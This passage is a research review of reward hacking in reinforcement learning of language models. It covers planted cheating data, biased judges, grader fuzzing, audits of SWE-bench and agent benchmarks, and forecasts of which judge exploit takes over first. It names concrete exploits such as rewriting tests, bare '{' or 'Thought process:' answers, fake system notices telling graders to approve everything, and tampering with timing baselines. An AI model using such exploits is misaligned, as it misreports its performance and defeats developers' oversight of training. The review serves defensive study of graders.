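Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also learned to cheat. They began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating and peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, cheating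 stayed near zero and the model's true score rose to about 0.78, so the examples caused the change in that model.

The larger Qwen models cheated far more than the smaller models, but size may not be the reason. Khalifa and colleagues trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. They trained all the parameters of the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B had the same size and training method as Qwen3-8B but did not cheat at all.

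In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave three models of about 3 billion parameters 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In all three models, the sharp rise in cheating came later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three percentages, so the percentage affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and at 45 to 52% when 10% or 20% did.

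Since the total was fixed, the number of cheating examples rose along with their share, and their effects cannot be separated in this experiment. But a comparison with the first experiment shows that fewer cheating examples had a much larger effect when they made up more of the data. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in under 20% of cases after about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, and in about 80% after 100 among 2,000.

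The examples also affected which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, cheated only by changing the target. This gives forecasters a reason to search the fine-tuning data for specific exploits as well as sample the model. Khalifa and colleagues describe the models' initial cheating only as near zero, so the experiment relates onset to the share of examples in the data but doesn't show what starting rate each share produced.

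### Biases planted in a judge

Wang and colleagues planted exploits in a judging model in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores how well an answer meets the task's criteria, and a second adds 0.5 to the score if it finds a planted feature in the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four features on two sets of tasks, general instructions and health questions. The feature came to dominate the model's answers in six of the eight combinations.

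They call the time until a bias's onset its discoverability, and try to explain it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio compares how common the feature is in good answers with how common it is in poor ones. For example, if 10% of good answers and 18% of poor answers praise themselves, the odds are 0.11 and 0.22, and the ratio is about 0.5. A ratio above 1 means ordinary training on the task should already favour the feature, as in trait hitchhiking.

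| Planted feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Favoured phrase | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Favoured word | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Features with lower ratios mostly took longer, with a rank correlation of −0.83, but there were only six runs, and the pattern weakens under other settings. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but comparing the two runs with each other contradicts this. With a bonus of 0.3, the format had a higher ratio than the favoured phrase (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1.0, and with the original bonus when they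 used only the first 30 steps. The odds ratio may still be useful for comparing features on the same tasks, where the original six runs are in perfect order.

A larger bonus led to earlier onset, but by less than the increase in the bonus might suggest. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the favoured phrase from step 133 to step 70, and the onset of the format from step 316 to step 262.

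Growth after onset, which Wang and colleagues call exploitability, seemed to depend instead on how reliably the untrained model could produce a feature when asked. They asked it directly for each feature 300 times. It succeeded in 95 to 100% of attempts for the favoured words, the closings and the self-praise, but in only 66% for the three-part format. The format was also the one that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the bonus, while the favoured phrase went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A developer could run this test before training, but one difficult feature is weak evidence for a general rule.

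Two combinations never became common: the polite closing on instructions and the format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely to discover them in time. They report no starting rates for either combination, so this remains a guess, but the discovery formula would predict it.

### Exploits that take several steps

With a planted reward, researchers can change the starting rate, the task or the bonus separately and see exactly when the exploit takes over. But most of the planted exploits are very simple. A model can add "silver" or a compliment to an honest answer and collect both rewards, and the grader accepts the addition on every prompt. Rewriting a test file is closer to a real exploit because the model does it instead of the task, but Khalifa and colleagues note that the cheating in their experiments is overt and takes a single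 turn.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) varied how hard an exploit was by putting the answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, either directly or as a calculation, so that 12 might become 3 × 3 + 3. A 7-billion-parameter model that could copy the answer directly earned nearly full reward within a few steps of training. Each added calculation, up to three, delayed this further, but the reward still ended close to 1 in every case. However, the prompt contained the whole exploit and the model could already do the calculations, so it did not have to discover a plan.

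An unplanned exploit may require a model to notice that it can edit a file, work out that the grader reads the file, make a change that raises the score, and leave the rest of the program working. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the starting rate is 1 in 10,000, and a rollout that completes only three steps gets no reward for the exploit. This rate is also less stable than the rate at which a model produces a single word. If training on honest programming tasks doubled the chance of each step, the full exploit would become 16 times as common before any rollout had been rewarded for it.

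## Audits that search the grader for errors before training

In the experiments with planted rewards, researchers knew the exploit because they had put it there. With an ordinary grader, an auditor first has to find out which wrong answers it accepts. The auditor can do this before training, because the false-positive rate for a given wrong answer depends only on the grader. The auditor collects wrong answers, submits them to the grader and counts how many earn the reward.

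To tell that an answer is wrong, the auditor needs a better standard than the grader under test, such as a stricter grader or a known correct solution. Answers that pass the grader but fail that standard are candidate exploits.

### Fuzzing faulty graders

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to graders for arithmetic, small Python functions, and tool calls (short structured messages that specify which tool a program should run and with what settings). Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a strict one for each kind of task. For example, the faulty arithmetic grader checked the first number anywhere in the response, and the faulty code grader ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text.

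Ray generated wrong answers by rule, gave each one to both graders, and repeated this with ten seeds. Ray also added the strict grader's checks one at a time to see which removed the most errors.

| Task | Wrong answers per seed | Share the faulty grader accepted | Most effective single fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | Require a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | Check the values of the settings |
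| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | Ignore printed text |

The strict graders accepted none of these answers, but Ray had designed those graders around the same list of faults. The percentages also depend on the mix of wrong answers. They would have fallen if Ray had added more of the kind that the faulty graders catch. A forecaster therefore needs a separate rate for each exploit.

A false-positive rate of zero can also be meaningless, as Ray found with three open-source checkers. The first, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but not in the marked form that Ray's strict grader required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rules of the task. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60. The third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could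 not parse any of them. Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of answers that a checker could parse, next to the false-positive rate. Coverage was 90% for math-verify, 76% for the SymPy checker and zero for jsonschema. A model in training would soon stop writing answers that the grader cannot parse, so a test on such answers does not show how the grader would handle the ones the model would write instead.

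Ray also measured how many tries a search needs to find an exploit using only the reward. The search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four tries in every trial. These results mostly follow from the false-positive rate. If 87% of a pool is wrong answers that the grader accepts, two random draws will include at least one of them 98% of the time.

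Ray then trained two simple optimizers against the graders. One kept the templates that scored well and altered them. The other was a tabular learner, which stores one adjustable weight per template. With the faulty graders, both ended with average rewards of 0.97 to 1.00, but only 15 to 18% of their answers passed the strict graders. Neither optimizer is a language model, and the pool contained plenty of exploits from the start. The experiment therefore shows that reward amplifies a grader's errors once the learner can sample answers that exploit them, but it does not test whether a language model would produce such answers.

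### Test suites that people train on

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026), Rajan audited graders that developers already use. SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source software, each with a test suite and a reference fix. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the reference fix, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Its patches passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%).

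The November version corrects this to 11 tasks, or 22.4%. On the other three tasks, the "exploit" was the correct fix, sometimes line for line. Rajan now runs every passing patch and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counts a task as hackable only if some passing patch behaves differently from the reference fix. This check matters more when the attacker cannot see the reference fix. In that setting, 31% of the passing patches from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, were the reference fix itself.

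The choice of attacker changed the result more than this correction did.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference fix | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

All three rows describe the same 49 test suites. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on some unrelated input may be a valid alternative. Rajan found 2 to 4 hackable tasks among 16 from R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks built for training.

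The audit's own tools also made many errors. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix, so they would have penalized correct solutions. A judging model then classified whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. A forecaster who trusted the judge would have set the false-positive rate to zero for six exploits that still worked.

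Rajan also looked at how often weak tests reward wrong code when nobody asks the model to cheat. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these patches against the reference fixes. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, and a model that reviewed those differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The same procedure gave 5.4% for training data from R2E-Gym. These rates are well below the attack rates, although the tasks and criteria differ. An attack can find wrong code that the tests would accept, but training rewards that code only if the model writes it.

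An attack can also miss grader errors that ordinary attempts run into. On a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard, leaving out tasks already fixed or excluded, and confirmed 12 incorrect patches across 8 other tasks.

Comparing an audit with pass rates is a weaker test than running the patches. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Models may have benefited from weak tests, but the gap could also arise because an attacker can exploit only tasks whose tests it can pass at all, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. When Rajan limited the comparison to tasks whose tests the attacker could pass, the difference was no longer clear for one attack run (p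 = 0.09). Pooling three runs left a modest effect (p = 0.014).

### Agents that attack an environment

Rajan's attacker wrote patches without working inside the environment, whereas an agent can try something there, see the result and try again. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 tasks that involve working in a computer terminal. They told the models to pass without solving the task and did not show them the grader's code. At least one attack succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later reported successful attacks on 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks involved, the number of successfully attacked tasks rose from 13 of 89 to 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful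 attacks, which appear to be the same ones, so the rate seems to depend on how researchers match attacks to tasks as well as on the graders.

Both groups also used their attackers to help repair graders. One agent attacks, another patches the grader, and further checks confirm that honest solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on 102 tasks with a relatively weak model, then tested the patched graders with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's attack success rate per attempt fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. When Opus 5 could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%.

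The same repaired graders therefore have an exploitability of 12% or 63%, depending on what the attacker can see. A model in training usually cannot read the grader's code, but it makes thousands of attempts and gets information about the grader from its rewards, so the 12% figure may understate what a long run could find. Nobody instructs the model to cheat, though, so neither figure can be used as its exploit rate at the start of training.

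How much an audit that finds nothing can show also depends on its attacker and number of attempts. In one task that involved writing fast GPU code, Zhong and colleagues saw attackers that could read the grader tamper with the slower program used as the timing baseline. Attackers that could not read the grader never found this exploit in 49 attempts. That result is still compatible with a success rate of nearly 6% per attempt, which would produce about 15 such exploits in a training step with 256 rollouts. Zhong and colleagues argue that the gap matters less if the attacker and the model in training are from the same generation, since they should think of similar exploits. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a training run.

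Fixing one exploit may only lead the attacker to another. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an agent that reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and builds a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. A coding agent then patched the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. The weakest designs ran the model's work and the grader in the same environment, and a small patch could not separate them.

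None of these three studies trained a model in the environments it attacked, so they measure how exploitable the environments are but don't test whether that predicts what a run will learn. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

### An audit checked against training

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made this comparison and preregistered the criteria for the main tests before the data existed. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. The stricter grader used about 105 further tests per exercise from MBPP+, an extended version of the set.

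Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and calculated each task's leakiness:

leakiness = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones / programs that pass the original tests

Leakiness differs from the false-positive rate because it also depends on how often the model solves the task. Suppose the original tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. If the model solves a task 60% of the time, another 10% of its programs are wrong but accepted, and the leakiness is 10/70, or 14%. If the model solves it only 5% of the time, almost 24% are wrong but accepted, and the leakiness is 83%. Because leakiness reflects what the model writes as well as how weak the tests are, it is a better guide to where reward will go than an attack rate.

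Zhang then trained two groups of runs on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests to set the reward in one group and the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five seeds per group and 400 steps of GRPO per run. Zhang did this with three small starting models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
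| Difference in that share between leaky tasks and the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Change in the overall share over 400 steps | None detected | Slight fall | None detected |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

Here a false positive is a program that earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. False positives made up 45.9% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs on the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, and 2.1% on the other 173. Task difficulty does not explain the pattern, since controlling for it left the correlation at 0.79.

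But false positives became barely more common during training. In the Qwen runs, their overall share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests, but this had almost no effect on skill. On 292 held-out tasks, the models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the extra tests. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

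Zhang also trained new runs for 800 steps, with three seeds per group for the DeepSeek and Llama models, and again found no growth. The evidence is strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the run.

The stricter grader also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and could confirm only 48% as wrong code. Many of the others failed because an extra test was wrong, used an invalid input or expected a different convention. Part of the correlation therefore arises because the two test suites give different results on the same tasks both before and during training.

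### Why location was predictable and onset was not

GRPO helps explain why the share of wrong programs among those that pass stayed flat, because it gives the same advantage to right and wrong programs that pass in the same group. If a third of the passing programs on a task are wrong, an update makes the right and wrong ones more likely by roughly the same factor, so the wrong ones remain about a third. Training specifically favours wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong. This happened in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, and that percentage did not grow either.

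The errors also shared little that training could reinforce across tasks. On the task with the largest persistent source of wrong code, all 55 confirmed examples were different programs. They looked like genuine attempts with mistakes, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepts an empty answer on every prompt, each success makes that answer more likely on all of them. The empty answer can also raise the model's reward by replacing genuine attempts that would have failed.

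So Zhang's audit could predict where wrong code would earn reward, but there was no onset for it to predict. The correlation was high because the model's mistakes had barely changed, so Zhang measured nearly the same quantity twice on the same tasks and test suites. If one exploit had spread to every task, tasks with zero leakiness would also have produced many false positives, and the audit's ranking would have lost much of its value.

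Leakiness also doesn't measure whether an exploit will grow. A grader with 15% leakiness could be rewarding hundreds of unrelated mistakes or a single exploit that will later dominate. Forecasting onset also requires the starting rate of a specific exploit, so Lyu and colleagues combine that rate with their audit of the judge.

Even for locating errors, 16 samples per task are few. If 5% of a model's programs contain a particular mistake that the grader accepts, 16 samples will miss it 44% of the time. The training rollouts later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean. The audit still helps decide what to repair, because the errors were concentrated. Zhang estimates that fixing the test suites of 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

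### Audits that continue during the run

Some developers of large models now use agents to attack the training environments before a run, and keep auditing during it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probes each environment for leaks and weaknesses. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again, repeatedly exposing further weaknesses, until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment. They still audited the environments throughout training.

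*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes what audits during a run can look for. Its developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments every one to three days. They searched for attempts to read the grader's files and for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning reward. They also reconstructed what the model actually did in the three best sessions in each environment. They confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it.

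To test how well an audit predicts which exploits a run will discover, developers would have to record the audit's list of exploits before training starts, leave some of them unrepaired, and count how many of those later earned reward. They would also have to count the exploits that appeared in training but were not on the list, which matter most in runs where nobody planted an exploit.

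## Predictions recorded before training from sampling rate times grader error rate

Lyu and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test on judging models. Before each training run, they recorded which of 14 kinds of empty answer they predicted the model would exploit first. The flaws in the judges were real, but Lyu and colleagues made the model more likely to find them by planting these wrong answers in its fine-tuning data.

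### A flawed judge that survived training

The work began with a puzzle that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, and a judging model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, in one run and a copy they had fine-tuned to check answers in another.

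On a fixed test, the fine-tuned copy recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, compared with 49% for the original. But after about 450 iterations of training against the copy, the reward jumped while the true score, as assessed by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Nothing like this happened with the original judge.

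Yet the original judge was easy to fool. When Huang and colleagues submitted answers with no content to 471 problems, it accepted bare symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time. The fine-tuned copy accepted them 30% and 11% of the time, so the original judge was about twice as vulnerable to gibberish, even though it was not exploited in training. Huang and colleagues suggested that the model in training was too weak to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues suspected instead that how often the model produced such answers at the start of training mattered, as well as how often the judge accepted them.

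### Separating the two factors

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge alone set the reward, and a hidden rule-based checker supplied the true score. None of the 14 wrong answers contains any real work. They include "{", "True", "C'est correct", random characters and a fake system notice telling the grader to approve everything. Another, taken from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

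Lyu and colleagues measured false-positive rates by submitting one fixed string of each kind to each judge on 471 problems, using the same prompt as in training. Such rates can depend heavily on the test conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a single colon as the answer to 49% of questions in a general set. Huang and colleagues used a different prompt and mathematics problems, and found that the same model accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time.

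The starting rates were too low to study as they were. Before any planting, the model gave one of the 14 answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the wrong ones. They divided the 14 patterns at random into three groups and rotated three doses among them, an arrangement known as a Latin square:

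| Share of fine-tuning examples for each pattern | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 patterns, including a fake explanation) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 patterns, including "Thought process:") | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 patterns, including "{") | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The rotation made "{" common in one starting model and rare in another, while each judge remained just as easy to fool with it. Exposure and the false-positive rate could therefore give different predictions for the same judge. Lyu and colleagues measured the starting rates from 4,000 samples for each combination of starting model and prompt set, which is about 5% of the number of rollouts in one run.

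One of their later runs shows how the calculation works. The starting model wrote that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct in 2.13% of its samples, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure was:

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded exploits per step

In 0.59% of samples, the model also wrote a fake explanation that calls the answer correct and promises a proof. The judge accepted 90% of these, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4. The explanation had a higher false-positive rate than the claim but a lower exposure, so the prediction from exposure was that the claim would reach onset first, as it did in the run.

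The main experiment had 36 runs. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, two sets of prompts (easy and hard) and three seeds. Nine more runs tested three other judges on hard prompts, and three control runs used a starting model with no planted answers.

### Which exploit came first

An exploit reached onset in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the winner was the pattern with the highest exposure.

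| Score | Winners ranked first, out of 12 | AUROC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Starting rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Accuracy of the judge | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate and exposure have similar AUROCs partly because many of the cases are easy. One of the core judges, xVerify, never accepted any one string on more than 0.4% of problems, so both scores rank its 84 cases near the bottom. Picking the winner within a run is a harder test, and the highest false-positive rate identified the winner only half of the time. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting rate.

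These 12 successes are not independent tests, because the runs shared three starting models. The data also don't show that a plain product is the best way to combine the two factors. Lyu and colleagues found that the score would still rank every winner first if the logarithm of the starting rate were given anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the logarithm of the false-positive rate.

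The results also offer an answer to the puzzle. On hard prompts, an exploit took over in all three seeds with the fine-tuned judge but in only one with the original. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The lowest exposure at which any exploit took over in the main runs was 1.92. With the original judge, the highest exposure passed that level only in the run where an exploit took over. The same explanation may hold for the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but nobody measured the starting rates of their 7-billion-parameter model.

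The threshold of 1.92 came from the core runs, so the nine runs with other judges are a fairer test of it. It correctly predicted whether an exploit would take over in eight of them. The exception had an exposure of 2.74 but no takeover. In the five runs with a winning exploit, exposure ranked that exploit first every time, while the false-positive rate did so in three.

The evidence that planting more examples causes more exploitation is weaker. In the core runs, 0 of 112 cases reached onset at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose, and 7 of 112 at the highest. This trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the test had little power because all nine onsets came from four patterns.

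### When it happened

Higher exposure also brought earlier onset, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across the 14 onsets in the main runs (two runs had a second one). For the 12 winners, Lyu and colleagues fitted this formula:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The exponent is close to 1, which fits the assumption that an exploit takes over after a fixed number of rewards, although the actual number varied from 234 to 804. The exploits that took over received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate because they became more common before onset.

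### Only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. The 24 core runs form 12 pairs that differ only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, an exploit took over on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but never took over.

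Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the planted answers on both hard and easy prompts. The difference came from the advantage of a rewarded exploit, which was about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it would still be about twice as large in a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. But their hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

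Other work links difficulty to hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, notes that a model can raise its judged score above its true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. At the starting accuracies here, the limit is 83 points on the hard problems and 24 on the easy ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles such as Wordle without training them, and most cheated more often as the puzzles became harder. Difficulty may therefore raise an exploit's starting rate as well as the value of each reward. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over sooner in coding runs that put easy problems first than under many other orderings. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when few correct answers compete with an exploit the model has already found.

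Exposure takes no account of how much each reward is worth, so Lyu and colleagues also tested a second score, which multiplies the starting rate p by the exploit's expected advantage:

p × (f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here f is the false-positive rate and q₀ is the share of all the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. Few planted strings had a positive score on easy prompts, where the judges accepted more than half of all answers.

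The new score raised the AUROC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from the easy prompts. On hard prompts alone, the AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.988. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis, but the score has no fitted parameters and takes almost no extra work, because the samples used to measure p can also supply q₀.

### Blocking one exploit

Lyu and colleagues then used the timing formula from the main experiment to record predictions for ten more runs. Four of them repeated a core run with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, as a developer might do after an audit. They picked runs in which the pattern with the highest exposure was not the one with the highest false-positive rate.

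Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners. Those three reached onset at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predictions of 55, 61 and 66. The false-positive rate predicted none of the winners, although choosing runs where the two scores disagree exaggerates the usual difference in their accuracy.

Exposure ranked the fake system notice too high because it does not account for expected advantage. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for ordinary answers, so the notice had almost no expected advantage and did not spread. The second score avoided this mistake but wrongly ranked the fake explanation above the claim about advanced algorithms, which won.

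In two of the four runs, the blocked pattern was the one that had originally taken over. Blocking it delayed the first takeover by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because another pattern soon took its place. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift in coding runs. When they blocked two of three kinds of exploit partway through training, the model moved to the third, which still earned reward. A developer who blocks only the most likely exploit may therefore gain little time.

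### Two planted answers at a time

In the main experiment, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were planted, far more than would be likely to slip into real data by accident. The other six runs used only two patterns each, one with the higher starting rate and the other with the higher false-positive rate. These patterns made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples, closer to the 1.2% share of cheating examples that got into the fine-tuning data of Khalifa and colleagues.

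| Judge | Planted answers, with exposure | Predicted onset (90% window) | First onset | Later onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim 3.33, explanation 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | Claim, 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim 3.37, explanation 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | Claim, 50 | Explanation, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" 4.33, "Thought process:" 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 50 |
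| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" 4.55, "Thought process:" 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Explanation 3.23, system notice 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | Explanation, 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Explanation 3.66, system notice 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | Explanation, 50 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure won all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would not have predicted the first four winners, and the starting rate alone would not have predicted the last two. Each run had its own starting model, so these six successes are more independent than the 12 in the main experiment. Across both experiments, exposure correctly predicted every winner for all nine starting models, while the starting rate did so for four and the false-positive rate for two.

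But these predictions were fairly easy, because the predicted pattern had more than twice the exposure of its rival in every run. Lyu and colleagues also prepared four starting models for another pair of patterns, but dropped them before training because the measurements could not reliably show that exposure and the starting rate favoured different patterns. How well exposure distinguishes between two exploits with similar scores is still an open question.

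The timing forecasts were less precise. All six onsets fell inside their windows, but the latest step in each window was about three and a half times the earliest. Every onset came early, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step, because the winners needed about as many rewards as in the main runs but received them faster, at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial rate. For a developer who plans to stop a run before onset, a forecast that is too late is more dangerous than one that is too early.

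### Takeovers by a second exploit

In three of the first four runs in the table, the pattern that initially lost had replaced the winner by step 300. Its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, so a forecast of the final behaviour based on exposure would have been wrong.

Group scoring explains the reversal. In the third run, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At the start it accepted about 22% of all answers, so both strings had a large expected advantage. "{" spread first because the model wrote it almost four times as often. Once "{" filled most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approached 69%, so the expected advantage of "{" fell to near zero, while that of "Thought process:" was still about 0.4.

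Three other runs, two in the main experiment and one with a blocked pattern, also had a second takeover. In all six cases, the later pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first. So exposure better predicts which exploit takes over first, while the false-positive rate may better predict which one lasts. A second takeover also requires the model to keep producing the second exploit after the first has taken over. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the explanation more often than the claim, but the model had stopped writing explanations, so the claim stayed dominant.

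A measurement of the starting model cannot capture such changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes this point more generally with a mathematical model of training. There, the condition for wrong answers that the grader accepts to increase relative to correct answers depends on the current state of the model being trained, so it can fail at the start of a run and hold later.

### Exploits that nobody planted

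None of the three control runs showed exploitation within 300 steps. A separate run used the fine-tuned judge from the puzzle and no planted answers, and the model produced only five of the listed patterns in 76,800 rollouts. If the timing formula held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps.

Other models have found such exploits much sooner. The 7-billion-parameter model of Huang and colleagues found one after about 450 iterations without anyone planting it, and Zhao and colleagues discovered the "Thought process:" flaw because one of their runs had collapsed into similar phrases. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to get higher scores from a GPT-4o judge by using headings and bold text at around step 400, while three other models looked normal. The models that found exploits may have had higher starting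 rates than the one Lyu and colleagues used, or training may have raised the rates before the exploits appeared. Without measurements from the starting models, we can't tell whether exposure would have predicted any of these cases.

Planting also made the forecast easier because Lyu and colleagues knew the exact strings that the model would write and submitted those to the judges. Small differences in wording can matter, since the false-positive rate of one string differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points. A forecaster who faces a natural exploit has to guess the wording as well as the kind.

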